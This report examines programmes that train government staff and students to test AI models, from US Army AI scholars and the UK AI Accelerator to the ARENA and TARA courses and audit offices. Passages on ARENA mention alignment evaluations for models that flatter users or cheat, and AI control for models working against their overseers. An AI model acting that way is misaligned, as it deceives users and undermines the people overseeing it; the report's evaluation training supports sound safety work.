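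The Army gave its scholars jobs that used their training and still put some of their careers at risk. A civil service could run into the same difficulty even without a formal promotion timetable. If senior posts go to people who have managed large teams or advised ministers, an official who spends two years testing models will have a weaker application.

A shortage of qualified candidates also limited the programme. In Fairbank's year, the Army nominated 20 officers and Carnegie Mellon rejected 12 of them as academically uncompetitive. The most technical track could take ten scholars a year but admitted three in 2021. An employer that wants staff trained to this depth may find fewer suitable candidates than it expects, even if it is as large as the US Army.

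The first scholars' service obligations start to expire in 2027, which will begin to show how many stay in the Army. Fairbank reports that graduates of one Carnegie Mellon programme that scholars attend had a median starting salary of $150,000 in 2024, before bonuses and shares. When their obligations end, the scholars will also have security clearances, which many employers value, and will be eight to ten years from a military pension.

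The Navy is piloting a shorter program, a one-year AI master's that 20 sailors and Marines were to start in summer 2026 (Edwards, 2026, *Naval Postgraduate School Unveils AI Master's Degree Program*). It is for officers who can already program or have a computer science degree, which helps explain how it can take half as long. The command that sent the students is identifying posts for them in advance.

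### A career field for AI officers

The Army has since created a permanent career field, 49B, for officers with these skills. The U.S. Army's *Army establishes new AI, machine learning career path for officers* (2025) announced it on 30 December. Officers in the field will build, deploy and maintain AI systems for uses that include battlefield decisions, supply and robotics. The announcement doesn't list testing models among their duties, though officers who deploy AI systems will presumably have to do some testing.

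Officers with a few years' service could apply between 5 January and 6 February 2026, and the Army planned to move those it selected into the career field by 1 October. DefenseScoop's *Army creates AI career field, pathway for officers to join* (2025) reports that it was unclear how many officers the Army wanted, and no count of those selected seems to be public. Applicants with strong technical or academic backgrounds had an advantage. Those selected receive graduate-level training. According to the French site Génération-NT's *L'IA s'enrôle officiellement*, they then owe three years of service, compared with five for AI Scholars.

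The field is also likely to grow. A review of officer careers marked operations research and systems analysis, the wider group that includes the 49 code, for expansion. Several other fields, including strategy, marketing and force management, will shrink, some perhaps by half, and their officers have three years to find a new specialism (Military Times' *Army officer communities face cuts in service-wide restructuring* (2026)). Some future applicants for AI jobs may therefore be people whose old jobs are disappearing. They would have a stronger reason to retrain than the academy's volunteers, but possibly less aptitude for it.

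Fairbank welcomes the new field but doesn't want the Army to put all its AI officers there. At AI2C, he says, infantry officers built the best infantry tools and logisticians built the best logistics tools, because they had dealt with the problems themselves. This is one participant's impression, but it supports the case for training caseworkers to test casework systems. An official who moves permanently into a corps of AI specialists will gradually lose the practical knowledge that made her useful.

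The Army is also hiring from outside. Task & Purpose's *The Army hopes to lure civilian tech workers* reports that the Army will let more civilians with experience in AI and similar fields join directly as lieutenants and captains. It normally takes fewer than 50 people a year this way, mostly doctors, lawyers and chaplains. The official in charge of personnel management wants people with three to five years in technology to work in operational units alongside officers who rose through the ranks, where each group would have something the other lacks.

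### Keeping the course and its graduates up to date

Carnegie Mellon revised the technicians' course every year, partly because the technology changed and partly because AI2C kept changing what it wanted technicians to do. Each revision made major additions and only minor removals, which suggests that most of what the earlier classes learned was still useful but that they had missed a good deal. Graduates of the 16-week version had half as much teaching as the fourth class.

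A graduate on a tour of two or three years will see two or three newer classes arrive at AI2C, each trained on a later version of the course, and working beside them is probably a good way to keep up. Graduates who have moved to an ordinary unit don't have that advantage, and the programme, as Savelka and colleagues describe it, offers no refresher course. The university could offer one cheaply by giving former trainees only the projects added since they left, because the projects are already on an online platform with automatic grading.

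An evaluation course would probably need to cut more material than this one did. Python and the arithmetic of confidence intervals will stay useful for years, but knowledge of which benchmarks are worth running, which settings change a model's score and how models cheat will go out of date sooner. It would make sense to teach the lasting material thoroughly once and the rest in short updates, perhaps twice a year, which would be required for anyone who wants to keep signing off test results.

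Revising a course also costs money, even when few people take it. Carnegie Mellon had a standing team that talked to supervisors, changed the projects and taught the next class, for 15 to 25 trainees a year. The cybersecurity academy changed training companies between its two classes, so neither could improve its own course. If a ministry buys a finished evaluation course, the course will be outdated by the second or third intake unless the contract also pays for revisions and for conversations with graduates' managers.

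Reliance on one university has political risks too. In February 2026 the Pentagon named Carnegie Mellon among more than 30 institutions where it might stop paying for service members' studies, as CBS News' *Carnegie Mellon University among schools Pentagon may block from tuition reimbursement* reported. Later that month Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, cancelled fellowships for senior officers at the university and other institutions. *Pentagon chief blocks officers from attending Ivy League schools* (Ma, 2026) noted that the Army's AI centre was based at Carnegie Mellon, and the centre did not immediately say how it would be affected.

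The damage so far appears to be small. The university told Aiken (*Pentagon to cancel military fellowships at Carnegie Mellon*) that the decision didn't affect its master's, certificate or training programmes, and according to the memo, five military students there would be affected. But if the Army had to leave, it would lose both the classrooms and the people who revise the technicians' course. The Navy runs less of this risk because it teaches its AI master's at its own postgraduate school.

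## Upskilling government data scientists: the UK AI Accelerator

The UK's AI Accelerator admits only civil servants who already work as data scientists or in similar jobs, so it skips the variables and loops that the soldiers who became AI technicians at Carnegie Mellon started with. The Government Digital Service (GDS), which sets digital standards for departments, launched it in March 2025 to turn data scientists into machine learning engineers. Data scientists mostly analyse data and build models to answer particular questions, while machine learning engineers get models working reliably inside live services.

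### Twenty-four days of building applications

Trainees study two days a week for 12 weeks, 24 days in all, and do their normal jobs on the other three days. Those 24 days cost about £6,500 in salary for an official who earns £60,000. The course is for data scientists at Senior Executive Officer and Grade 7, two mid-career grades, and for principal data scientists (Government Digital Service, *Celebrating AI Appreciation Day with AI Accelerator*, 2025). Trainees assess their own skills before they start, which is a weaker filter than the cybersecurity academy's aptitude test, but most of the screening comes from requiring them to be data scientists already.

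GDS runs the course with Decoded, a training company. The curriculum includes responsible AI, the design of generative models, data quality and cloud AI services. Trainees spend a third of the time on real projects and hackathons, in which teams build working software within a time limit. They use PyTorch and scikit-learn to develop models, Docker to package software in containers and Flask to give it a web page. One trainee built a prototype that forecasts temperature, cloud cover and hours of sunlight to predict solar power output.

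The first cohort had 25 places, according to the government's launch announcement, *New bootcamp upskills Whitehall coders into AI specialists*, and 24 people finished. The second began in September 2025 and produced 25 graduates from 17 organisations, bringing the first year's total to 49. The second cohort's final group projects covered chatbots, large language models, machine learning and retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system finds relevant documents and gives them to a language model before it answers.

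If 25 people came from 17 organisations, at least nine of them sent only one person. A graduate of the programme can build a useful chatbot alone, but an evaluator needs a colleague who can check the work.

Some departments wanted more places than a shared cohort could give them. The Northern Ireland Statistics and Research Agency was the first to pay for its own cohort, which included a pilot for analysts who wanted to become data scientists. Government Digital Service's *One year of AI Accelerator* (2026) lists the three pathways now on offer: Data Analyst to Data Scientist, Data Scientist to AI Accelerator, and AI Accelerator for Engineers. Government Transformation's *Government Digital Service expands public sector AI training programme* confirms that the total of 49 covers only the two shared cohorts. In July 2026 Mian (2026), the top official at GDS's parent department, DSIT, told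 Parliament's Public Accounts Committee that multiple cohorts would run during 2026/27. No later count of graduates seems to be public.

### Few permanent posts to move into

In the sign-up form for the September 2025 intake, GDS described the AI Accelerator Programme's aim as moving data scientists into machine learning engineering roles. Ministers had set a less ambitious aim at the launch, promising that participants would return to their departments and build AI tools there. GDS has published graduates' praise for the course but not how many changed jobs, so it is impossible to tell which outcome was more common.

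About half of the roles that the civil service advertised in digital and data campaigns in 2024 went unfilled, and 70% of departments reported difficulty recruiting and keeping people with AI skills, according to the Public Accounts Committee's findings in Think Digital Partners' *Government faces uphill struggle with AI* (2025). In early 2024, the government put digital vacancies across the civil service at 15%, against a target of 10% by 2025, in a written answer reproduced in Streetguide's *Parliamentary Written Question*. The two figures are compatible because the 15% is a share of all digital posts, while the 50% is a share of those that departments were trying to fill.

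Digital staff have grown slowly as a share of the civil service. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chilling Lack of Cyber Experts in UK Government* reported that they made up about 4.5% of it in 2023, compared with 8 to 12% in industry. Mian put the share at about 5% in July 2026. To reach its target of 10% by 2030, the government has to double the share in four years, after raising it by roughly half a point in the previous three.

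The AI Accelerator can't do much to increase the number of digital staff, because data scientists are already counted. A data scientist who completes the programme and becomes a machine learning engineer also leaves a post to fill. The pathway for analysts might add a few people, if the government doesn't already count them as digital staff.

Posts stay empty partly because of pay and partly because of limits on headcount. Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Permanent Secretary* (2026) summarises a May 2026 letter in which Mian admitted that departments may be unable to recruit permanent digital staff even when they have the need and the money, and may rely on contractors instead. GDS can train machine learning engineers, but it can't create jobs for them or control whom departments hire, what mix of staff they employ or how they apply its pay framework.

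Headcount limits strengthen the case for training evaluators. A department uses up a post when it hires a specialist from outside, as UK AISI does, but not when it teaches one of its own data scientists to test models, although it does lose some of that person's previous work. This argument holds even though outside specialists are probably better evaluators at first.

It is unclear how many more evaluators Whitehall needs. Mian told the committee that the government has no clear forecasts of its demand for AI skills. The National Audit Office's *Effective government workforce planning is key to delivering productive, resilient and affordable*, published the same month, recommends that the government get a clearer picture of its skills gaps in digital, data and AI before recruiting, training and reskilling staff.

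A reorganisation has also put the course and UK AISI, the country's main employer of evaluators, under different departments. GDS and UK AISI both belonged to DSIT until July 2026, when the prime minister moved GDS to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport and the institute to the Cabinet Office, according to the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes*. A scheme to lend Accelerator graduates to the institute would now need both departments' agreement.

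### The Data Science Accelerator

The Data Science Accelerator was an older, cheaper programme similar to the AI Accelerator. GDS and the Office for National Statistics (ONS) started it in 2015 for analysts with little or no experience of data science. Each analyst spent one day a week for 12 weeks on a project from their own job, with a volunteer mentor from elsewhere in the public sector.

The admission rules in *Introduction to the Data Science and Data Visualisation Accelerator programmes* focused on the applicant's project. The applicant's line manager and a senior manager had to agree that it tackled a business problem, that failure wouldn't matter too much, and that the applicant already had access to the data. The training was free, and people who had never written code could apply, but the organisers asked them to finish a self-study course in R or Python first.

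The scheme's main demand was on the time of mentors, who gave at least three hours a week, or about five working days per trainee over the 12 weeks. ONS Data Science Campus' *Accelerator programme* says the scheme would not survive without them. By early 2024 around 400 people from over 100 organisations had graduated, some of them perhaps from a parallel course in data visualisation. That is about 45 a year, close to the AI Accelerator's first-year total.

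No evaluation of the programme's results seems to be public, so the evidence on careers is anecdotal. Rachel Keay, a mentor at the UK Hydrographic Office, reported that one of her two trainees was promoted to a data scientist role. According to the ONS Data Science Campus's *The data science graduate programme*, members of the first cohort of a separate two-year ONS programme were securing "highly competitive" data science jobs in the civil service. That is a stronger claim, but they had far more time to learn than Accelerator trainees, with three protected days a month in the first year, and the programme did not admit people from outside the ONS until a later intake.

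In early 2024 the ONS was still looking for mentors for a round starting in May. By 13 June the official guidance described the programme as inactive and no longer an ONS responsibility. NHS England and the Department of Health and Social Care have continued the model for their own staff, with a cohort scheduled for July to October 2026.

Indulkar (2026), in *My 12-week journey on the Data Science Accelerator Programme*, describes joining an earlier NHS cohort as an analyst with no experience of machine learning. During the programme, she built a random forest, a model that combines the votes of many simple decision trees, to help direct patients on a weight management programme to the right level of support. She also learned to keep her code under version control and to write it so that another analyst could rerun the work. NHS England's data scientists want to help develop the model for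 use in the live service.

### The Imperial fellowship

Imperial College London runs a nine-month AI Policy Fellowship for senior civil servants. Its 2025 cohort had 20 fellows from 16 departments, according to Imperial Policy Forum's *Empowering civil service leaders to harness AI’s potential*. Each fellow designed a research project with an academic mentor.

| | AI Accelerator | Data Science Accelerator | Imperial fellowship |
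|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | Experienced data scientists | Analysts new to data science | Senior civil servants |
| Time | Two days a week for 12 weeks | One day a week for 12 weeks | Nine months, with four sessions in person |
| Main support | Decoded's trainers | A volunteer mentor | Imperial academics |
| Final work | A group project on an AI application | A model or analysis for the trainee's own job | A policy research project |
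| Graduates | 49 in the first year | About 400 by early 2024 | 20 in 2025 |

The fellows' projects show that the programme's content is far from what an engineer would study. One examined the UK's prospects for trading in AI for health. Others asked how AI will affect the civil service workforce, whether explainable AI (methods that show why a system reached a decision) could suit safety-critical uses, and how departments could adapt language models to summarise research evidence. Somebody who finishes such a project can question a supplier or brief a minister, but this is the reading level at best. Four days together fall far short of the immersion that Collins and Evans require for interactional expertise, although the mentoring adds some.

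At the last session, officials from the government's AI incubator and its Evaluation Task Force discussed with the fellows how to judge whether an AI tool is worth having. Imperial Policy Forum's *From Theory to Practice* lists five principles from the discussion. Departments should measure processing times and error rates before they introduce a tool, so they have something to compare the results with. They should collect users' opinions as well as formal measurements, avoid mistaking routine monitoring for evidence that the tool caused a change, and randomise where they can. They should also ask staff how long a task took last week instead of how much time the tool saved, because people are poor judges of time saved.

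This is good advice, and an official could follow it without writing any code. But it concerns whether a tool improves a service, which a capability evaluation doesn't measure. A chatbot could pass every test in Inspect, UK AISI's evaluation software, and still not save a benefits office any time. It could also save a lot of time while giving a few claimants dangerous advice, which comparing processing times wouldn't reveal.

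### What data scientists already know about evaluation

An Accelerator graduate could probably learn to run evaluations quickly. Anyone who has built a chatbot through a cloud service has written code that sends prompts to a model and collects the replies, which is what the simplest solvers in Inspect do. Docker containers can serve as sandboxes for testing agents. Retrieval-augmented generation may be the most useful topic, because people who build these systems see the same model answer well or badly depending on which documents the software gives it. Differences in the software around a model, called the harness, are also why one model can have two scores on ARC-AGI-3.

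Data scientists also know to test a model on data held back from its training. The same caution applies when they evaluate a company's frontier model, but they can't hold data back themselves, and the benchmark questions and answers may be in training data they can't see. They have to write new questions and keep them private, or look for signs that the model has already seen the benchmark.

Building software and attacking it call for different attitudes. A hackathon team can stop once it has shown that its application works, but an evaluator has hardly started at that point. With Indulkar's triage model, for example, a builder wants to know how often it picks the right level of support. An evaluator would also ask how often it sends seriously ill patients to the lightest level, and whether it does so more for some groups than for others.

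The AI Accelerator has a large ethics component covering transparency, accountability and bias, and testing for bias is a kind of evaluation. The published outline doesn't mention red-teaming, marking free-text answers or reading transcripts for signs of cheating. GDS could teach some of this without lengthening the course. Each group could spend two of its project days trying to break another group's chatbot and writing up the failures, and the builders would then have to say which ones matter. Two days isn't enough to train a red-teamer, but the exercise would show GDS which trainees have a talent for it.

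### Teaching people to teach

Forty-nine graduates a year is few for a government that wants AI in every department. Training trainers is one way to reach more people. The Evaluation Task Force, a joint Cabinet Office and Treasury unit, does this at its Evaluation Academy and has tested the results in a randomised trial. The Academy teaches policy evaluation, which means finding out whether a policy worked, how, and whether it was worth the money. This is unrelated to testing AI models, but a department counting staff with "evaluation skills" could easily confuse the two.

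The Evaluation Task Force's *Evaluation Academy* (2025) describes a five-day course over two weeks. Participants, who had about two years' experience of policy evaluation, studied three of the ten modules in the first week, with coaching on how to present them. In the second week they taught those modules to one another. Afterwards each was supposed to teach at least two sessions a year in their own department.

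The trial had 118 volunteers and 63 places. The Task Force drew lots within each department, and the 55 people who missed out went on a waiting list for the November course. Both groups took the same survey before and after the course, and 114 people completed it both times.

| Outcome | Effect of the offer of a place | 95% interval | Effect in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence in teaching evaluation, on a scale of 1 to 5 | +0.84 | 0.60 to 1.08 | 0.92 |
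| People in government they could ask for advice | +8.0 | 2.2 to 14.0 | 1.25 |
| Score on a knowledge test | +3 points | −1 to +7 points | 0.22 |

These figures compare everyone who got the offer of a place with everyone who didn't. Seven of the 60 people in the first group never turned up, which dilutes the effect. Dividing by the share who attended gives a rough estimate for those who took the course:

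0.84 ÷ (53/60) ≈ 0.95 points of confidence.

The same correction raises the knowledge gain only from 3 points to 3.4. A small gain is not very surprising, because participants started with an average score of about two-thirds and the course was meant to improve their teaching more than their knowledge. The test conditions may also have hidden some of the gain. Those who took the course sat the final test in silence with an invigilator, while the others answered online at their desks, where they could have looked things up.

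Still, confidence rose by nearly one standard deviation while knowledge barely changed, which is a reason for caution about the testimonials that training programmes publish. One AI Accelerator trainee said, "I can already confidently and entirely build an AI app". She may well be right, but a trainee whose app fails on half of its inputs could say the same.

Before the course, participants typically knew about seven people in government whom they could ask for advice, and the course roughly doubled that number. These larger networks could matter a good deal for AI evaluators, especially those who are the only evaluator in their department and have nobody nearby to ask whether a strange result comes from the model or the test.

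The method is attractive because the 53 people who attended could together give more than 100 sessions a year. The trial covered only the trainers, so it is unknown whether those sessions teach anyone anything. The method also needs people who already know the subject. Few departments have anybody with two years' experience of testing AI models, so a similar academy for AI evaluation would first have to train its own experts, perhaps Accelerator graduates who had spent a year or two on the work.

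GDS could copy the trial more easily than the course. It describes the AI Accelerator as competitive, so it presumably turns away people who are good enough to take part. It could choose among qualified applicants by lottery and offer the rest a place in the next cohort. Both groups could then take a practical test, such as finding the fault in a finished evaluation. If the second group was still untrained a year later, GDS could also compare the jobs the two groups held. With 25 people in each group, an effect would have to be very large, about 0.8 standard deviations, for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Pooling four cohorts would lower that to about 0.4, but would take two years at the present rate of two shared cohorts a year.

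## A one-week course in model evaluation: the ARENA programme

The Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, or ARENA, is a full-time course in London for people who want to become AI safety engineers. One week covers building and running model evaluations, which is much closer to an evaluator's job than the application-building that GDS teaches its data scientists. Eight classes had finished the course by the end of June 2026. Few if any of the students were officials, and all of them had to program well to get in, so the results show what a short course can do for strong applicants.

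The ARENA programme lasts five weeks. Students can skip the first week if they already know the basics of neural networks and PyTorch, the software they use to build these networks. The second week covers transformers, the type of network used in language models, and mechanistic interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model. The third covers reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it. The fourth covers evaluations, and the fifth is for a project. Students spend most days programming in pairs, with teaching assistants available to help.

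A department could probably teach ARENA's evaluations week by itself to people who can already program. The 2024 class studied evaluations before reinforcement learning, the next class studied them after it, and ARENA saw no substantial difference in how students engaged with either subject. In its call for applications to the January 2026 class, ARENA (2025) warned that its chapters are connected and that anyone who missed some would have a disjointed experience, but this may be overcautious for evaluations.

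### What students build in the evaluations week

The week has two main tasks. Students build a multiple-choice benchmark and run current models through it, and then they build agents.

Students begin with threat modelling, which means working out how a model could cause harm and what it would need to be able, or inclined, to do. Some of their tests are for dangerous capabilities, such as breaking into a computer. Others are alignment evaluations, which look for tendencies that a model's makers don't want. For both kinds, students have to turn a vague worry into something that a question can measure. If the worry is that a model tells people what they want to hear, students have to decide what that would look like in a single answer and how to tell it apart from an honest mistake. This takes no programming, and if the harm were a wrong benefits decision, a caseworker might do it better than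 an engineer.

Next, students write a Python program that prompts a language model to write test questions. The program can produce far more questions than a student could write by hand, but somebody still has to read them, because a model may repeatedly write the same question in different words. Students then load the questions into Inspect, UK AISI's evaluation software, and use them to test models.

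For the agent task, students build a simple agent, then add scaffolding (much the same thing as a harness) to improve its performance. This lets them see a score change while the model stays the same. Since 2025 they have built their agents in Inspect too, because ARENA now considers it the industry standard. In 2026 ARENA added material on AI control to the week, covering ways to use a model safely even if it is working against the people in charge of it.

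Students in the evaluations week need to be able to write Python with little help, but the mathematical requirements are lighter. ARENA sends students exercises on PyTorch, linear algebra and einops, a tool for rearranging arrays of numbers, but these are mainly preparation for the other weeks. In the evaluations week, students send requests to trained models and don't need to know how to train one.

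The mathematics evaluators need is statistics, and the course seems to teach little of it. Some students who finished in June 2026 told ARENA they wanted more guidance on baselines, statistical significance and what separates a strong evaluation from a weak one. Red-teaming was among the subjects students most often asked ARENA to add.

### Getting in

Applicants fill in a form, which should take no more than 90 minutes, and then take a coding test of short programming puzzles. The last stage is an interview. ARENA looks for technical aptitude, especially in Python, and for people who are likely to work on AI safety rather than on AI development in general.

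The class that began in May 2026 had 571 applicants. ARENA's report gives the number of offers as 30 in one place and 35 in another. The larger number fits better, since eight people couldn't come and 27 started. With 35 offers, about one in 16 applicants got a place. Of the 26 who finished, 12 had a doctorate or were working on one, and eight had already worked or done research in AI safety.

It is hard to say how much of the evaluations material career civil servants need a course for. ARENA's students thought they could have learned it alone in 1.3 weeks, compared with 3.3 weeks for the reinforcement learning material. One reason for the short estimate may be that UK AISI's *Tutorial* for Inspect has worked examples of multiple-choice tests and agents in a sandbox. But people often don't finish what they could teach themselves. One student said the main benefit of ARENA was not speed but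 "the structure and motivation for it to actually happen".

### Ratings out of ten

ARENA asks students to rate their skills before the course and again on the last day. According to ARENA, the average self-rating for evaluations rose from 4.5 to 7.9 out of 10 in the January 2026 class (ARENA 7.0) and from 3.7 to 7.3 in the May class (ARENA 8.0).

| Class | Students surveyed | Skill in evaluations, before and after | Confidence in designing one, before and after | Enjoyment of the whole course |
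|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.0 (April–May 2025) | 28 | 3.9 → 7.5 | 4.2 → 9.0 | 9.3 |
| 6.0 (September–October 2025) | 27 | 4.2 → 7.0 | 5.2 → 8.7 | 8.9 |
| 7.0 (January–February 2026) | 29 | 4.5 → 7.9 | 6.4 → 9.3 | 9.7 |
| 8.0 (May–June 2026) | 26 | 3.7 → 7.3 | 5.0 → 8.1 | 8.8 |

The gains are large and consistent, and the students surely did learn something. The numbers are still poor evidence of how much.

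Students' standards for rating themselves can change during the course, which can distort the measured gain. Someone who rates herself 5 at the start may discover how much there is to know and decide that she had really been a 3. If she finishes at 7, the survey would show a gain of two points, but by her new standards she gained four. Students in class 6.0 raised this problem, so ARENA asked later classes whether, looking back, their first ratings had been accurate. In class 7.0, roughly equal numbers said they had rated themselves too high, too low and about right. Most of class 8.0 thought they had been about right, but a significant minority said they had underestimated themselves, which would make the measured gain too big. It would be better to ask everyone on the last day to rate both their current skill and their skill at the start, so that both ratings use the same scale.

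Mood may also affect how participants rate themselves. The two classes that enjoyed the course most, ARENA 7.0 and 5.0, also gave themselves the two highest final ratings for evaluations. Good teaching could explain both results, and four classes are too few to settle the question. But participants fill in the survey at the end of an intense month among new friends, when they are unlikely to be at their most self-critical.

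Class 8.0 also shows that students can be confident in evaluations without being able to judge their quality. Students finished more confident in evaluations than in interpretability or reinforcement learning, yet during the evaluations week some asked how to tell a good evaluation from a bad one. They also found that the week's exercises gave less immediate feedback on whether their work was on track. A beginner whose faulty evaluation still produces a score can easily feel that it went well.

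After class 6.0, ARENA concluded that its students could work on designing and building safety evaluations for frontier models. The ratings can't support that conclusion. In the Evaluation Academy's trial, likewise, higher confidence did not mean more knowledge. ARENA has reported no test of skill at the end of the course, and its coding test comes before the teaching and measures programming. The Army's AI technicians at Carnegie Mellon, by contrast, took a skills test at the start and end of each semester.

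ARENA could fix this with little effort by setting a practical exercise on the last day. The people who won places but never came, eight in class 8.0 and nine in class 7.0, could serve as a small comparison group, since they had passed the same coding test and interview.

### Jobs, and who would have got them anyway

ARENA lists UK AISI among the employers of its former students, along with METR and Apollo Research, which also test frontier models. It does not say how many former students each has hired, so it is unclear how many of UK AISI's evaluators took the course.

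ARENA's surveys count confirmed full-time jobs in AI safety, some of which are doctoral places. At the end of the 2024 class, ARENA reported four such jobs among 33 students. Class 5.0 had eight, class 6.0 had four, class 7.0 apparently had none and class 8.0 had six, for a total of 22 among 143 students, or about 15%.

Most of those people would have had the jobs without the course. All six in class 8.0 had job offers before it began, and so did most of the eight in class 5.0, some of whom came to ARENA to prepare for the work. If at least five of those eight had offers, the course led to at most 11 of the 22 jobs, and perhaps far fewer, because some students in the other two classes may also have arrived with offers.

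A survey on the last day will miss jobs that people find later, and in class 8.0 another six students were applying for one. Two of them said the opportunity came directly from being at ARENA. ARENA doesn't seem to have published a later count.

Students who already have a job are the more useful precedent for a department. An official about to move to a post in model testing would take the course for the same reason as the employed students in the ARENA 5.0 class.

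### Cost

ARENA charges nothing. It pays for travel, accommodation and meals but gives no stipend, so students or their employers bear the cost of five weeks away from work.

The foundation Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, gave ARENA £817,200 in 2025. If the money paid only for classes 5.0 to 7.0, it came to about £9,700 for each of the 84 students. Open Philanthropy's *Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator* (2024) records an earlier grant of £245,895, which comes to about £7,500 per student if it covered only the 33 students of autumn 2024. Both figures are rough, because the grants may also have paid for writing new material, and ARENA may have had other income.

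Five weeks' salary for an official on £60,000 would add about £6,800, bringing the total to around £16,500. A London department would save on accommodation. If it taught only the evaluations week, the salary cost would fall to about £1,350 a person, and it would also have to pay any teachers.

Some people will also find that the work doesn't suit them. Two of the 33 students in 2024 finished the course less certain that AI safety was the right field for them. ARENA counted this as a useful result, but a commenter on its report doubted that five weeks with all expenses paid was a cheap way to find out, and suggested a hackathon instead. A department could run a similar two-day exercise before releasing anyone for longer.

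### TARA: fourteen Saturdays

The Technical Alignment Research Accelerator, or TARA, teaches ARENA's material to people who can't leave their jobs or families for a month. Its first class met in Sydney and Melbourne on 14 Saturdays from March to May 2025, from 9.30 to 5. Each session began with an hour's lecture, and students worked in pairs with help from a remote teaching assistant.

Each TARA Saturday covered about one day of ARENA. At that pace the whole curriculum would have taken 25 weeks, so TARA left out reinforcement learning. Three Saturdays were on evaluations, and the last three were for a project. Outside the project weeks, students studied on their own for nearly three and a half hours a week. The course took about 143 hours in total, just under four working weeks, and about 33 of those hours were on evaluations.

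Selection was much looser than ARENA's. TARA had 46 applicants for 21 places and chose on written applications, without a coding test or an interview. Nineteen of the 21 finished. The organisers asked everyone for a deposit of 150 Australian dollars and returned 165 to those who attended at least ten sessions and completed a project, which may have helped. Studying with others may also have helped, because students estimated, on average, only a 42% chance of completing ARENA's curriculum alone.

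The weaker filter led to differences in skill within pairs, which some students felt held them back. The organisers are considering coding tests and interviews for later classes. A department that put policy officials and data scientists in the same class would probably have a worse version of this problem.

TARA cost 899 Australian dollars a student, or a little over £400. The rooms were free and volunteers did the organising, so a department would have to pay more. Each extra student cost only 382 dollars until the class needed a second teaching assistant. For a civil servant on £60,000, 14 working days away from the office would cost about £3,800 in salary. Teaching on Saturdays would avoid that cost but exclude many people with children or other caring duties.

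The evidence on what TARA's students learned is no better than ARENA's. Each week TARA asked students how confident they were that they could explain the main ideas to a newcomer. This is more concrete than asking for a rating out of ten, but nobody checked whether they could explain them. The projects come closer to a real test. Some students wrote benchmarks for Inspect Evals, a shared collection of tests that run in Inspect, and others built their own evaluations. If the collection's maintainers accepted a student's benchmark, an outside expert would in effect have marked the work. No count of accepted benchmarks seems to be public.

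Three students found part-time work in AI safety because of their projects, and a fourth got a place on a research programme. This is a respectable result for 19 people, since TARA's students were mostly earlier in their careers than ARENA's, though again there is nothing to compare it with.

### Governments and the course

No government seems to have announced sending staff to ARENA or TARA. ARENA's lists of students' occupations have no category for officials, although one or two could be among the six people listed as "other" in class 8.0.

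ARENA's recruitment makes it unlikely that many civil servants would attend. It advertises mainly on a job board for high-impact careers, in AI safety groups and on its own mailing list, and it prefers people who will go on to work in AI safety. An official who planned to return to a benefits agency and test its chatbots might lose a place to a physicist who wanted to join a research lab. Managers may also be reluctant to release staff for five weeks.

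A government could more easily borrow the material. ARENA publishes its exercises online, has let TARA teach them, and said in 2025 that it wanted to support outside groups and write for a broader audience than its own students. Graduates of the AI Accelerator already know Python and PyTorch, so GDS could add the evaluations week to the end of their course. GDS would have to teach the statistics itself and find a teaching assistant who has tested models, probably on loan from UK AISI.

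UK AISI staff have given talks and careers advice to several ARENA classes, and students learn using software that the institute develops. The institute is helping to train outsiders whom it may later hire, and the same week of teaching could be open to officials from other departments.

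## Auditors who learned to examine algorithms: the Netherlands Court of Audit

Government auditors who examine algorithms mostly ask for documents, look at data and interview the people responsible, whereas ARENA's students learn about models by running them. A national audit office checks whether ministries spend public money lawfully and manage their programmes well. Several European offices now apply the same methods to software that helps officials decide who gets a benefit or which business to inspect.

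The Netherlands Court of Audit has published its method for auditing algorithms and its findings. In 2022 it examined nine government algorithms and found that three met all its basic requirements. Its auditors had an advantage over graduates of the US cybersecurity academy because examining organisations was already their job, so they could use what they learned without changing posts.

### The white paper for public auditors

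In 2020 the audit offices of Finland, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and the UK wrote *Auditing machine learning algorithms*, a guide to examining systems that derive their rules from data. According to the *White Paper on Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, a summary by Germany's Bundesrechnungshof, the guide draws on pilot audits, earlier audits of software projects and scientific research. It contains a risk-based catalogue of audit topics, and a separate tool produces a questionnaire for each audit. The AI Standards Hub's *Auditing machine learning algorithms* describes it as a guide for auditors who know some quantitative methods but are not machine learning experts.

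In *Auditing Machine Learning Algorithms*, an article about the paper, Beckstrom asks whether auditors need highly specialised knowledge and answers "not necessarily". Beckstrom, then chief data scientist at Norway's audit office, reasons that much of the work resembles an audit of any other project. An auditor can ask whether the agency had a clear goal, and whether anyone will maintain the model once the consultants leave. But he also expects the agency to have ample documentation and staff who understand the model. If it has neither, an auditor without technical knowledge can report the gap but can't say whether the model works.

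The UK National Audit Office's *How to audit artificial intelligence models* sets a higher standard, under which auditors need to understand the main principles of machine learning, common programming languages and the basics of cloud computing. The two positions are compatible if the members of an audit team divide the work. The table gives a rough division, based on Beckstrom's article and on the questions in *Framework for the assessment of responsible AI*, which Norway's Riksrevisjonen drew partly from the white paper.

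| Question | Evidence | Who could answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Did the agency set a clear goal? | Plans and interviews | Any auditor |
| Can it maintain the model without the consultants? | Contracts and staffing | Any auditor |
| Did developers test the model on the data they trained it on? | Records of how they divided the data | An auditor who knows some statistics |
| Does the model make more mistakes about one group than another? | Results for each group | An auditor who knows some statistics |
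| Would a different model have done better? | Code, data and a rival model | A machine-learning specialist |
| Can someone else reproduce the reported performance? | Code, data and computing | A machine-learning specialist |

An untrained auditor might accept an agency's claim that its model treats men and women equally because it never receives anyone's gender. Riksrevisjonen rejects this defence, because a model can pick up the same pattern from information that correlates with gender, such as vocational education. Its auditors prefer to count the model's mistakes, for example how many women it wrongly selects for a check compared with men.

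Riksrevisjonen rates each answer low, medium or high, counts these as 0, 0.5 and 1, and calculates a percentage for each principle. One of the six questions on equal treatment is whether the system discriminates. An agency that scored high on the other five would get 83% even if its system did discriminate, so readers should look at the individual answers as well as the percentages.

### Nine Dutch algorithms

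The Netherlands Court of Audit developed its own framework for *Understanding algorithms* (2021). *Developing an Audit Framework for Algorithms*, an article on the project, reports that lawyers, IT staff and data scientists defined the same terms differently, so they first had to find a common language. The framework covers governance, the model and its data, privacy, and IT management, and ethical principles apply to all four. Unlike the white paper, it also applies to simple systems that don't use machine learning.

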